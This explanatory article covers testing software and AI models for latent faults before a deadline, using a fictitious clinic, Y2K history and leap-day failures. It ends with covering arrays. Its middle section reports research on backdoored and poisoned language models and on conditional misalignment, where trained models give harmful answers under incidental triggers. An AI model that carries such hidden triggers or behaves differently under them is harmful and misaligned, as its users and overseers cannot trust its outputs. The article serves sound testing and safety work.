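# Testing AI systems for hidden faults before a deadline: what verification can and cannot guarantee

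## Latent faults, triggers and deadlines

A computer system can have a defect for years with no visible effect. A calendar routine that mishandles leap days gives correct answers on all other days. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives) can respond normally to nearly every message and badly to the few that contain a particular phrase. Developers and auditors who must vouch for an AI system before a deadline have to look for such defects, because the conditions that expose them may not occur naturally until it is too late to repair anything.

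Much of the vocabulary for this kind of testing comes from the engineering of dependable computers. A *fault* is a defect in code, data or a trained model that can cause wrong behaviour. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour itself, as seen from outside the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an *error* between the two. An error is a wrong internal state, such as a wrong date in a patient's record. Later processing may overwrite it before anyone notices, or it may stay in the record for months before it causes a failure.

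A *latent fault* is a fault that causes no failure until some condition, its *trigger*, holds. Avižienis and colleagues, who use the terms "dormant fault" and "activation pattern", observe that most faults left in large, complex software are triggered by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them very hard to reproduce. A trigger that is a date is easier to test, because a tester can specify the date and set a clock to it.

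Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, which can differ from its *specification*, the exact statement of what it must do. If a specification leaves out leap days, a program can meet it in full and still fail its users.

### The clinic system

The clinic in this example and its numbers are fictitious. The clinic runs three pieces of software together. A conventional booking program offers appointments and works out when patients are due back. A small risk-score model, trained on the clinic's records from 2025 and 2026, uses a few numbers, including the patient's age, the days since the last visit and the day of the year, to estimate how likely the patient is to miss an appointment. A language-model assistant answers patients' messages. It gets the date from a line that the booking program writes into its prompt, the text the model receives with each message.

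The system must work through Tuesday 29 February 2028. The clinic installed it after the leap day of 2024, so no part of it has run on a leap day in service, and the risk-score model's training records include no leap days.

### Where a date gets in

The surrounding program is the obvious place for a latent fault. If the booking program schedules a yearly check-up by adding one to the year, on 29 February 2028 it produces 29 February 2029, which does not exist. Depending on the underlying software, the program crashes, stores the impossible date or changes it to 1 March without warning.

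A date can also trigger a fault in the data when the code is correct. If the clinic keeps its opening hours in a table with 365 rows, one per calendar day, a correct program will find no entry for the leap day. The risk-score model has a subtler version of this problem. In an ordinary year 1 March is day 60, but in 2028 it is day 61. Every later date also shifts by one, and 31 December becomes day 366, a value absent from the training records. The model will still return a score, without a warning. The shift may hardly affect the score, but nobody can tell from the score alone.

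A trained model has no clock. It has only the date stated in the prompt, if there is one, and whatever its training left behind, and the two can disagree. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured in two ways which year models treat as current. The first was to ask them directly. The second was to give them fragments of the form "In 2027 there" and find the first year at which present and future verbs ("is", "will") became more likely than past ones ("was"). With no date in the prompt, both methods gave a year within one year of when the models' later training data ended.

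The researchers then stated a year in the prompt, testing 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. A small model that they had trained for such prompts named the right year for 94.6% of the targets, but its verb tenses fit that year for only 1.7%. Larger models did not reliably close this gap. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of those tested on tense, named the right year every time, but its verb tenses fit that year for only 53.3% of the targets.

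An assistant that replies "29 February 2028" when a tester asks for the date has stated it correctly, but may still treat time differently in other answers. It is unclear how much this matters to the clinic. The mismatch was worst for distant years, and the small model's tenses were correct when the prompt gave the year as 2029. The study also tested years rather than single unusual days, and did not examine whether a wrong tense leads to wrong advice.

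The wording of the date line may also matter. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) reports that changing only the format cut accuracy on time-limit tasks by 30 to 60 percentage points in models that had seemed perfect. Those models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so stronger models may not show a drop of the same size. Even so, trying several wordings takes little effort.

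### Accidents, backdoors and side effects of training

The fault in the 365-row table is accidental, but people also put latent faults into systems deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues list "timing bombs" among the malicious kinds. A *backdoor* is a latent fault that someone has deliberately put into a model, together with its trigger. In announcing research on how to detect backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes them from tampering with code, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. An attacker poisons a model by training it to respond to a trigger phrase with a behaviour the attacker has chosen. That behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no suspicious line of code to find. The trigger can also be a date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which manipulating the current year set off backdoor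 behaviour.

Training can also produce conditional behaviour that nobody intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that a model trained further on computer code with security holes begins to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the mixture. On the standard test questions the dilution appeared to work, with bad answers below 0.4% even when insecure code made up nine-tenths of the training data. But when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, 22.3% of answers were bad, even with insecure code at only 20% of the mixture. Nobody had planted the instruction as a trigger, but it resembled the context in which the bad examples had appeared.

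Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, but similar behaviour has appeared in models that nobody had set up to show it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found it in commercial models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. One example is rejecting true facts when the question comes in a particular format. They trace it to incidental patterns in training data that developers often cannot see. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model from a standard training pipeline that complied with harmful requests far more often when a harmless formatting instruction followed them.

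Reading the training data beforehand is a weak defence against hidden faults. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that assembled 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but have effects chosen to surprise human auditors. It cites an older case in which training on outdated bird names was enough to give a model a 19th-century persona. Leading AI models predicted the side effects better than people did, so automated review may help.

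None of these unintended triggers is a calendar date, so the idea that the clinic's assistant might have picked up a leap-day quirk from its training is a conjecture, though a plausible one. The origin of a fault matters to a tester mainly because it affects where to look. Calendar mistakes cluster around the calendar's irregularities, which a careful person can list. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. Nobody designs a side effect of training, so a tester has no intentions to guess at, and the best clue is the training data.

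### What testing can establish

People who call a system "verified" may mean different things. Testing runs the system on some cases, and a pass is evidence about those cases. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody will ever run. A statistical claim gives a failure rate with a confidence level, and it relies on the sample resembling real use.

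The clinic's tests on forty dates show only that those forty dates passed. A proof might cover the booking program for every date from 2000 to 2100, but it would not cover the year 2101 or anything missing from the specification. A large sample of everyday messages could put an upper limit on the assistant's failure rate on ordinary days, but it would provide very little evidence about the leap day, which is one date in 1,461. Even if testers drew 1,000 dates at random from a four-year span, they would have about an even chance of missing 29 February, since (1460/1461)^1000 is about 0.50.

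The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote the best-known statement of the limits of testing, which is that it can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People usually quote the line alone, but Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, presents it as a corollary of an argument about one piece of hardware. A machine at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers (27 binary digits each). That allows 2^27 × 2^27 = 2^54 different multiplications, about 18 million billion. Each took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the full set would take about 11,400 years, which fits Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000.

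The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra reasons that every one must still be correct, because nobody knows in advance which few users will need. As long as testers treat the circuit as a black box, they can only sample its behaviour, and they may miss entire classes of critical cases. His remedy is to reason from the circuit's structure. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he makes the same point and draws the same conclusion for software, that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

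So the argument applies only to black boxes with more possible inputs than anyone has time to run. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an example with few enough inputs to test them all, a function that should work for any date within 10,000 years of today. That is about 7.3 million dates, and at a thousandth of a second each, a computer can test them in roughly two hours. A test of every value in a stated range is a *sweep*, and a completed sweep does show the absence of failures in that range.

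It does so only if two further things are true. First, the *expected-result rule*, which the test uses to decide whether an output is right, must itself be correct. Testers call such a rule an oracle, and for many systems a good one is hard to find. If the clinic's testers wrongly believe that 2028 has no leap day, a program with the same error will pass their sweep.

The system must also give the same output every time it receives the same input. A function that only does calendar arithmetic normally does this, but a language model that picks its words partly at random does not. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison, all of them for fish dishes. When they then gave it an innocuous remark about being bored on a fishing trip, it answered badly 8.7% of the time. At that rate, ten independent tries at the same remark would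 produce no bad answers about 40% of the time (0.913^10), so a sweep that ran each message once would prove little about such a model.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline limits how much testing can be done. If sixty days remain and each test takes ten seconds, one machine can run 518,400 tests in sequence. More machines can run more tests in that time, but any repairs and retesting must also fit within the sixty days.

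Testers may also learn from the deadline which condition to simulate. Dijkstra demanded correctness on every input because nobody knows which inputs will come up, but the clinic knows that one of them will be the date 29 February 2028. Its staff can set the system's clock to that date and run it long beforehand, which is called a *clock-forward test*. They still won't know which patients will turn up, what they will write, or what state the records will be in by then. If the clinic simply had to open on 1 September, the date would limit the time for testing without indicating what to test, and a backdoor phrase would be no easier to find.

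A shared date can also make every copy of a system fail at once. Suppose 200 clinics run the same software. A fault triggered by an unusual patient record will strike one clinic, then another some weeks later, so the first failure warns the rest. A leap-day fault strikes all 200 on the same day, and a standby copy doesn't help because it runs the same program and reads the same date. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies help against hardware that breaks independently, but a repeatable design fault calls for a backup that was designed and built separately. The change of year from 1999 to 2000 was the largest trial of this kind. A column in Communications of the ACM lists an automated radio station in New Zealand and the issuing of British birth certificates among the unrelated systems it disrupted.

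## How Year 2000 faults were found and fixed in time

Most Year 2000 faults arose because programmers stored the year as two digits, so that 97 meant 1997. This was sensible in the 1960s, when data was often stored on punched cards with 80 columns and storage was very expensive. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that the habit persisted mainly because programmers did not consider that their programs might still be running in 2000. Thomas, a software engineer, led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Year 2000 services for several years in the 1990s, so he knew the work at first hand and also had a stake in its reputation.

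A program can sort, compare and subtract two-digit years correctly as long as they all belong to the same century. In 1992 a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds, because she was born in "88" and 92 − 88 is 4. In 1997, a program calculating the years left on a bank card that expired in "00" would get minus 97. About a tenth of Visa's swipe-card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

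Year 2000 projects also had to look for related faults. Some programs used 99 in the year field to mark the last record in a file, which would fail in 1999 at the latest. The clocks in some personal computers could not pass from 1999 to 2000. The year 2000 was also a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Some programmers knew about the 100 but not the 400 and got 2000 wrong, although those who thought every fourth year was a leap year got it right by luck. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports in *Y2K* that 18 months of Defense Department tests found almost as many leap-year faults as faults from the change of century.

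### Finding what needed repair

Organisations worked through much the same steps everywhere. They listed their systems, decided which ones needed attention, repaired and tested them, and put them back into service. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) set out these steps for US federal agencies. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

Compiling the inventory was difficult. GAO told agencies to include telephone equipment and building systems as well as computers. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed, and one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. An organisation that knew which programs it ran might still lack the latest source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a large British group and found that none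 of them was confident of rebuilding the key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had corrected their own copies of the code without documenting the changes, and had since left.

The next step was to rank the systems by importance and by the date each was likely to fail, which could be before 1 January 2000. In late December 1999, card terminals made by Racal began rejecting valid cards in British shops because their software looked four working days ahead. If the clinic's booking program offers appointments six months ahead, it will likewise have to handle 29 February 2028 at the end of August 2027, so that is the deadline for repairing the calendar code.

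Programmers looked for the faults by scanning the source code, running tests, or both. The scans often relied on lists of words that programmers might have used to name dates. In *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, a column written before the deadline for *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist David Parnas objected that such lists seemed to assume that programmers spoke only English and never misspelled a word. He also argued that a system without a clock is not necessarily safe, since it may receive dates from another system and pass them on. By this reasoning, the clinic's assistant needs testing too, because it gets its date from the booking program.

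The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. About 10% of them, or 83, had some function that depended on the date. About three of those 83 (4%) had date faults, or 0.4% of the total. The faults were in a subtraction routine, and some involved the leap day. Kraft classed every controller as critical because the company has to stop a process and destroy the food if it cannot be sure that the food was properly cooked. If Kraft had tested only 100 controllers chosen at random, it would have had about a 68% chance of missing all three faulty ones.

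Thomas takes these figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, but he also quotes much higher ones. A British government campaign put the failure rate at around 5% for embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and around 15% in manufacturing. At those rates, Kraft would have had 42 or 125 faulty controllers. Nobody can reconcile the figures without knowing what counted as a failure in each case.

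### Repairing the dates

The most thorough repair was *date expansion*, which rewrites every two-digit year as four digits. Thomas considers it the best solution because it leaves no date ambiguous. It was also expensive, because programmers had to change programs, files and databases consistently and coordinate the change with every organisation that exchanged data with them.

*Windowing* leaves the stored data unchanged. The program works out the century from a rule such as "00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 means 1920 to 1999". This took many small changes and cost less than expansion, but programmers could easily overlook a place that needed the rule. A window also covers only 100 years. A hospital that applied this rule to birth dates would have read a patient's birth year of 15 as 2015 instead of 1915, and calculated her age in 2000 as minus 15.

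Windows also work only for a limited time. Any system that still used this rule on 1 January 2020 read the year 20 as 1920, and its calculations across the new year failed as they would have in 2000 without the repair. A subscription that ran from July 2019 to June 2020, for example, would have been recorded as ending in June 1920. Thomas, writing in 2017, said that nobody knew how many systems were still approaching the end of their window. In *Y2K*, an essay on the episode's lessons for AI, James Koppel says that many companies had used makeshift repairs to postpone the problem by 20 years. Parnas had warned that it would then return when people knew the old code even less well.

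A variant called the sliding window moves with the current date, so it never runs out. In 2000, a program with a window covering 80 years back and 19 years ahead reads 20 as 1920. In 2001, it reads 20 as 2020, so a record from 1920 is now misdated by a century.

Many companies replaced their old systems. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because they made more profit from it. Most companies then added new features as well. Projects ran late, and since the deadline could not move, managers often cut testing short. Thomas says that when these replacements later failed, the press rarely reported it as a Year 2000 failure, so published lists of Year 2000 failures are probably incomplete.

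### Testing at four levels

GAO warned agencies that testing might take more than a year and more than half of the budget, because they had to check both each converted system alone and how scores of them worked together. Many agencies were already late, and as of May 1998 agencies reported that only about 40% of their most important systems could handle the date change, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998).

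In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules that gave testers something definite to test against. No value of the current date may interrupt a system's operation. Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000. Every stored or exchanged date must state its century, or an unambiguous rule must determine it. Programs must treat 2000 as a leap year.

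GAO's testing guide of November 1998, which The IT Law Wiki summarises in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, has four levels of test:

- *Unit testing* takes one piece of software alone. At the clinic this could be the function that adds a year to a date.
- *Integration testing* runs related pieces together, for instance that function and the table of opening hours.
- *Acceptance testing* runs a complete system, such as the whole booking program, with real operational data.
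- *End-to-end testing* covers a set of systems that jointly carry out a core task. GAO's *Defense Computers* says that it should come after the other three. At the clinic, a tester posing as a patient would ask the assistant for an appointment on 29 February 2028 and follow the request through the booking program and the risk score.

A fault can escape every test at one level and appear only at the next. For example, a function that adds a year to a date may return a valid date in a format that a table of opening hours does not accept, and no unit test of the function would reveal that. GAO recommended an isolated test facility, so that test data would not contaminate the live databases, and tests with the time set both forward and backward.

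Some organisations found serious faults by setting the clocks forward across entire installations. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks, which the company needed to pay its staff, did not work. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000. It expected them to run normally, but they failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome in London, testers set the system clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999. After midnight, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

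All three stories come from Thomas. He heard about the Dome from the head of its Year 2000 project, but he took the Chrysler story from the Cooperation Center and the Swedish one from a website, so the details of those two are less certain. The Chrysler test shows the main advantage of testing a whole site together, which is that it can find faults nobody suspected, such as the one in the door locks. But a test that only crosses midnight on New Year's Eve doesn't check what happens on 29 February.

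After testing, repaired systems went back into service beside unrepaired ones. GAO advised agencies to build "bridges" and "filters", small programs that convert dates from one format to another, and in some cases to run the old and new versions in parallel. It wanted acceptance testing finished by autumn 1999 to leave time for correcting errors found in use. Its rule of thumb was that formal testing finds 80% to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear in operation. This extra time gave less protection against date faults than it might seem, because a few months of normal use in late 1999 could expose mistakes made during repairs but not faults that occurred only once the date reached 1 January 2000.

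### Parnas's objections

Parnas distrusted the reports of success that came out before 1 January 2000. He rejected the claim that planned tests of critical dates were adequate, quoting the software engineer Harlan Mills, who called planned testing "a source of anecdotes, not data". He argued that a programmer who overlooks a situation when writing the code may also fail to test it. For example, a team that tests only 1 January and 29 February 2000 can miss faults on dates it didn't think of.

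He also objected to having specialist teams test systems one at a time. Suppose two teams use windows to repair two systems, with the first window starting in 1920 and the second in 1950. The year 35 then means 1935 in the first system and 2035 in the second. Each system passes all its own tests, and the fault appears only when they exchange records.

Parnas wrote that, by some estimates, 70% of first fixes are wrong, and he saw no reason why programmers who did not know the old code should do better. He gave no source for the figure. That figure is hard to reconcile with how little went wrong in January 2000, unless testing caught most of the bad repairs. If both it and GAO's rule of thumb held, 70 of every 100 repairs would be bad, and testing would find 56 to 63 of those and miss 7 to 14.

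### What got through

Testing missed a fault in PathLAN, a program that the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's child would have Down's syndrome. The program based its estimate on blood tests and the woman's age, weight and length of pregnancy. Women with a high estimated risk could then have a definitive test. From the beginning of January 2000, the program miscalculated the mothers' ages and reported many high-risk pregnancies as low-risk.

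Thomas says that more than 150 women received wrong results, and that the problem was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The official 2001 inquiry supports the number but not the account of the discovery. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a University of Glasgow thesis that reconstructs the events from the inquiry's report, Chozos counts 158 women and says that the hospital corrected the fault on 23 May. Women had the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so the first affected babies were not due until June.

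According to the inquiry, nurses noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back. One of them, at another hospital, telephoned about this in mid-January, two weeks after the fault took effect. Soon afterwards she reported a woman who had received a low-risk result even though her age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. A member of the laboratory staff asked the colleague who had recently tested the program for Year 2000 faults. The colleague assured her that the testing had been done correctly, and the investigation ended there.

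A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring. In May, a laboratory worker corrected the dates of birth of two mothers and saw that the calculated risk did not change. When the man who maintained the software finally looked at it, he found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

Sources disagree on the consequences. Chozos reports two late abortions and two births of children with Down's syndrome, while The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news report on the inquiry, gives two abortions and four births. The newspaper says about 4,000 women were screened during the period, so roughly 4% of the results were wrong, and a single low-risk result would usually have looked plausible. But most of the women affected were over 35, and the service treated everyone over 35 as high-risk, so an automatic check of the results against that rule would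 probably have exposed the fault within days. The earlier test made matters worse because staff took it as a reason to dismiss the evidence.

In the Pentagon's case the repair itself caused the failure. At midnight Greenwich time on New Year's Eve, a computer at a ground station for spy satellites broke down (Myers, 2000, *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails*). At the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January, the Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon explained that engineers had tested the repair in sections, which turned out to be incompatible. They had not tested it as a whole because that would have meant stopping the system, which officials had decided not to do. *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000), a Voice of America report of the same day, gives the same account from Bacon. The failure is close to what Parnas had warned about, except that the incompatible parts belonged to one system.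 In GAO's terms, the Pentagon had skipped a test well below the end-to-end level.

The severity of the failure is less clear. Bacon said that the interruption lasted a few hours, and that a manual workaround then restored about 50% of the system's capacity, rising to about 90% over the next two days. According to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, the Chicago Tribune reported that photographic satellites were almost blind for nearly three days, which Bacon denied. Thomas describes a complete loss lasting 2.5 hours, then several days with very little data, from five satellites. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the systems are secret. A reporter asked Bacon why the department had not shut the system down for a test if it had as many overlapping systems as he claimed. He said officials had expected the repair to work and preferred to keep the system running.

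### Whether the effort was needed

So little failed in January 2000 that many people decided the threat had been a myth or a fraud. According to Koppel, the sceptics' main evidence is that countries and companies that had not invested in repairs also had few problems. The Cooperation Center compared countries' spending on repairs in 1999 with their number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for their number of digital systems. Spending was about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. If repairs had prevented a disaster, one would expect Venezuela to have suffered visibly more than the United States.

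Thomas replies that latecomers benefited from work others had already paid for. Once early customers had pressed a supplier to correct its product, later customers could use the correction too. Repairs also became cheaper. In 1996 they cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the figure to pass $4 by 1998, but better automated tools cut the cost to a few cents.

Staff could also learn of a fault from a failure at another site. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, a control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got 0 where it needed a positive number, and shut down. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to override their own system by hand.

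This reply works well for shared products but less well for programs that an organisation wrote for itself. Sheffield had developed PathLAN in-house, and according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, no other British hospital used it for the same purpose, so nobody else's correction could have helped. Places that spent little presumably had home-made programs too, so their good fortune needs another explanation. Thomas suggests that systems depended on each other less than people had feared, so single failures did not spread.

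Tests of unrepaired equipment are better evidence that the work was needed, because they showed what would have happened without it. The clock-forward tests did this, and Britain's Ministry of Defence also admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. None of this shows that organisations spent all the money well. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but concedes that the estimate has little evidence behind it. He also concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services, and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. CBS News reported in *Blind Eyes In The Sky* that the Pentagon spent $3.6 billion, which its deputy secretary, John Hamre, defended as prudent. It seems that much of the work was necessary but that an unknown amount of the spending was not.

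### What made the problem tractable

Koppel, who works on programming tools, hopes that preventing unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) will go as well as the Year 2000 programme did. He explains the programme's success by comparing it with the COVID-19 pandemic. The Year 2000 problem had a definite end and no adversary, so a bank that had finished its repairs did not face a new variant that undid them. People could also change a date to see what would happen if they did nothing. Throughout the programme, testers also knew what kind of fault they were looking for, and programmers could usually read the code that contained it.

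The clinic's booking program still has all of these advantages, but its trained models have only some of them. The clinic knows that its risk-score model's data has never included day 366, and it can test that case much as Kraft tested its controllers. But an unintended side effect of training has no standard form, as a missing century does, so testers cannot search a model for it.

The clinic also cannot read a model as it would read a program. The man who repaired PathLAN needed only 37 minutes because he could inspect and change the faulty code. A model's weights contain no such code. If the supplier retrains the assistant, its behaviour may change even on dates the clinic has already tested.

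Changing the date, however, is easier than it was at Chrysler, because a tester only has to edit one line of the assistant's prompt rather than close a plant. But the assistant may not follow the new date in everything it writes, as the experiments with verb tenses showed.

Whether testers face an adversary depends on where the fault came from. Nobody designed the Year 2000 faults to escape the tests, and the same is true of an accidental calendar mistake at the clinic, but someone designs a backdoor to escape them.

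## Listing the conditions and the correct behaviour

People testing for Year 2000 faults knew roughly what they were looking for, but the clinic's staff know only their deadline. Before running any tests, they have to write down which conditions might turn a hidden fault into a failure, and what the system should do under each one. Otherwise they can't tell from a test whether the system behaved correctly.

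### Dates from calendars and counters

Many date conditions come from irregularities in the calendar, such as leap days, year ends and the nights when clocks change. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 2000) lists many cases. On 29 February 1992, an airport car park in San Diego gave a customer a ticket dated 30 February, then billed him $3,771 for 342 days when he came back on 6 March. In 1993, a German steelworks set its clock by a radio signal, which jumped from 1:59 to 3:00 when summer time began. Steel ingots therefore cooled for an hour less than intended, and the still-molten metal damaged part of the plant.

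Date handling can fail even in a year without a leap day. Chris Barton's 1999 New Zealand Herald article *Y2K* describes how the newspaper's editorial computers locked up at midnight on 28 February 1999 and showed the next day as 29 February. The computers had been through an extensive Year 2000 upgrade, and nobody could explain the fault. The clinic therefore has reason to test the step from 28 February to 1 March in 2027, as well as the leap day in 2028.

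Other dates come from counters. A computer stores a count in a fixed number of binary digits, and when the count passes the largest value that fits, it may wrap round to an earlier value or crash the program. Many systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, using 32 binary digits, one of which holds the sign. This count reaches its largest possible value, 2^31 − 1, on 19 January 2038. GPS satellites traditionally send the week number in ten binary digits, so it returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. This happened in August 1999 and April 2019 and will happen again in November 2038.

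Testers should recalculate risky dates themselves. Barton's list, for example, puts the 1999 GPS rollover at week 10,000, but the count began in 1980, so week 10,000 falls in 2171.

Some counters reach their limit on days that look ordinary. A hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., collapsed on 19 September 1989, which Neumann explains was 2^15 (32,768) days after 1 January 1900. To find such a date, a tester has to know where each count starts and the largest value the counter can hold.

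A date limit can also matter years before it arrives. If the clinic's booking program schedules booster vaccinations ten years ahead, it will have to handle dates beyond the 2038 limit from 19 January 2028, six weeks before the leap day.

Digital certificates, which let one computer verify another's identity, have expiry dates. According to Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate*, one expired certificate interrupted encrypted web traffic to the company's cloud storage worldwide, while unencrypted traffic continued. The expiry date is easy to find because it is written in the certificate.

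### Dates that affect trained models

The clinic's two models add conditions that cannot be found on a calendar. The assistant's training data ends at its *training cut-off*, and it has no later information unless someone supplies it. If the cut-off were the end of June 2026, the assistant's information on drug warnings would be 20 months out of date by the leap day. The assistant does not suddenly fail on the cut-off date, so to see the effect, testers need questions whose correct answers have changed since then.

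If another company hosts the assistant's model, that company may retire it on a date the clinic does not control. Requests may then fail, or a successor model may answer them. If a successor answers, the assistant may seem to work, but the clinic's earlier test results are for a model it no longer uses.

The risk-score model is vulnerable to seasonal shifts in its data. Its training data covers 2025 and 2026, so it includes only two Februaries. If one of them had an unusually bad flu season, the model's estimates may be inaccurate for February 2028.

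A law or a price can also change on a set date. Neumann reports that in 1992 all of Iowa's liquor licences expired on 28 February and the new ones did not take effect until 1 March, so no licence was valid on the leap day. If the clinic has one price list that ends on 28 February and another that starts on 1 March, the assistant will find no price for 29 February in a leap year.

### Three date faults

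On 1 January 2022, email stopped moving through servers that organisations ran on their own premises with Exchange, Microsoft's mail software. Microsoft's *Email stuck in queue starting from "2022/1/1 00:01:00 UTC+0"* puts the start at 00:01 UTC. The fault was in the filter that scans messages for malware. Updates to the filter had version numbers made from the last two digits of the year, the month, the day and four more digits. The number for 1 January 2022 was 2,201,010,001, which was too large for the 32-bit format the software tried to store it in, whose limit is 2,147,483,647. The corresponding number for the day before, 2,112,310,001, was within the limit, as were those for all other dates in 2021. Writing dates this way therefore made the format run out in 2022, 16 years before the 2038 limit.

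Searching the code for date-related words, the method Parnas criticised, could easily have missed a date hidden in a version number. Setting a server's clock forward might also have missed it, because the number came with an update that Microsoft had not yet issued.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, failed on 29 February 2012 because a program added one to the year, the same mistake that the clinic's booking program might make. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), each new virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs a customer's software) had to create a certificate valid for one year. A program called the guest agent set the certificate's end date to 29 February 2013. Because that date does not exist, the agent could not create the certificate and stopped.

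The physical server waited 25 minutes for the agent and then restarted the virtual machine. After three failures it reported a hardware fault. Management software then moved the server's virtual machines to other servers, where the same thing happened. Automatic recovery therefore spread the failure until a safety threshold halted it. Azure kept its clocks in UTC, so the failures began at 4 p.m. on 28 February in California.

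Virtual machines that were already running did not need a new certificate. The failure required both the date and a new machine, so testers who set the clock forward and watched only existing machines would have missed it.

A leap-year fault can also stay hidden until December, as one did at an aluminium plant that stopped on the 366th day of 1996. Accounts differ on where the plant was. The Cooperation Center report that Thomas quotes places it in Western Australia, but a few lines later refers to the shutdown of "the New Zealand plant". Neumann identifies it as Tiwai Point in New Zealand, names its general manager, and reports that five smelting cells overheated beyond repair, at a cost of more than NZ$1 million. His account is more detailed and consistent, so the plant was probably in New Zealand.

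Neumann also contradicts the Cooperation Center's account that a warning saved the sister plant in Tasmania. He says the plant failed in the same way two hours later. Under either account, testing only days 1 to 365 or only 29 February would have missed the fault.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Azure's fault occurred only when two conditions held at once, and a tester cannot know in advance which two will trigger a fault. Suppose the clinic lists ten conditions: today's date, the time of day, the wording of the date line, the kind of request, the appointment date requested, the patient's date of birth, the time since the last visit, and the message's language, length and route (such as website or phone app). If each has four values, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten seconds per test, one machine would take 121 days to run them all.

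A *covering array* is a much shorter list of tests that still includes every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. This one covers every pair for three conditions with two values each:

| Test | Date | Request | Patient's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 February | Book | Ordinary day |
| 2 | 28 February | Cancel | 29 February |
| 3 | 29 February | Book | 29 February |
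| 4 | 29 February | Cancel | Ordinary day |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so these four tests will trigger any fault that depends on just two of the conditions. They cover only four of the eight possible triples, so they can miss a fault that needs all three conditions, such as one that affects only patients born on 29 February who cancel on 29 February. *NISTIR 7878*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ways to measure this kind of coverage for any list of tests.

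The clinic's ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in all. Each test covers 45 of them, so the clinic needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests. The true minimum is higher because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. Östergård and Stevens (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, give 21 as the minimum for seven conditions with four values each, and ten conditions cannot need fewer. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found 24 tests that cover every combination for each pair of twelve such conditions. Removing two of the conditions leaves a valid list for ten, so the clinic can cover all its combinations in 24 tests, which take four minutes.

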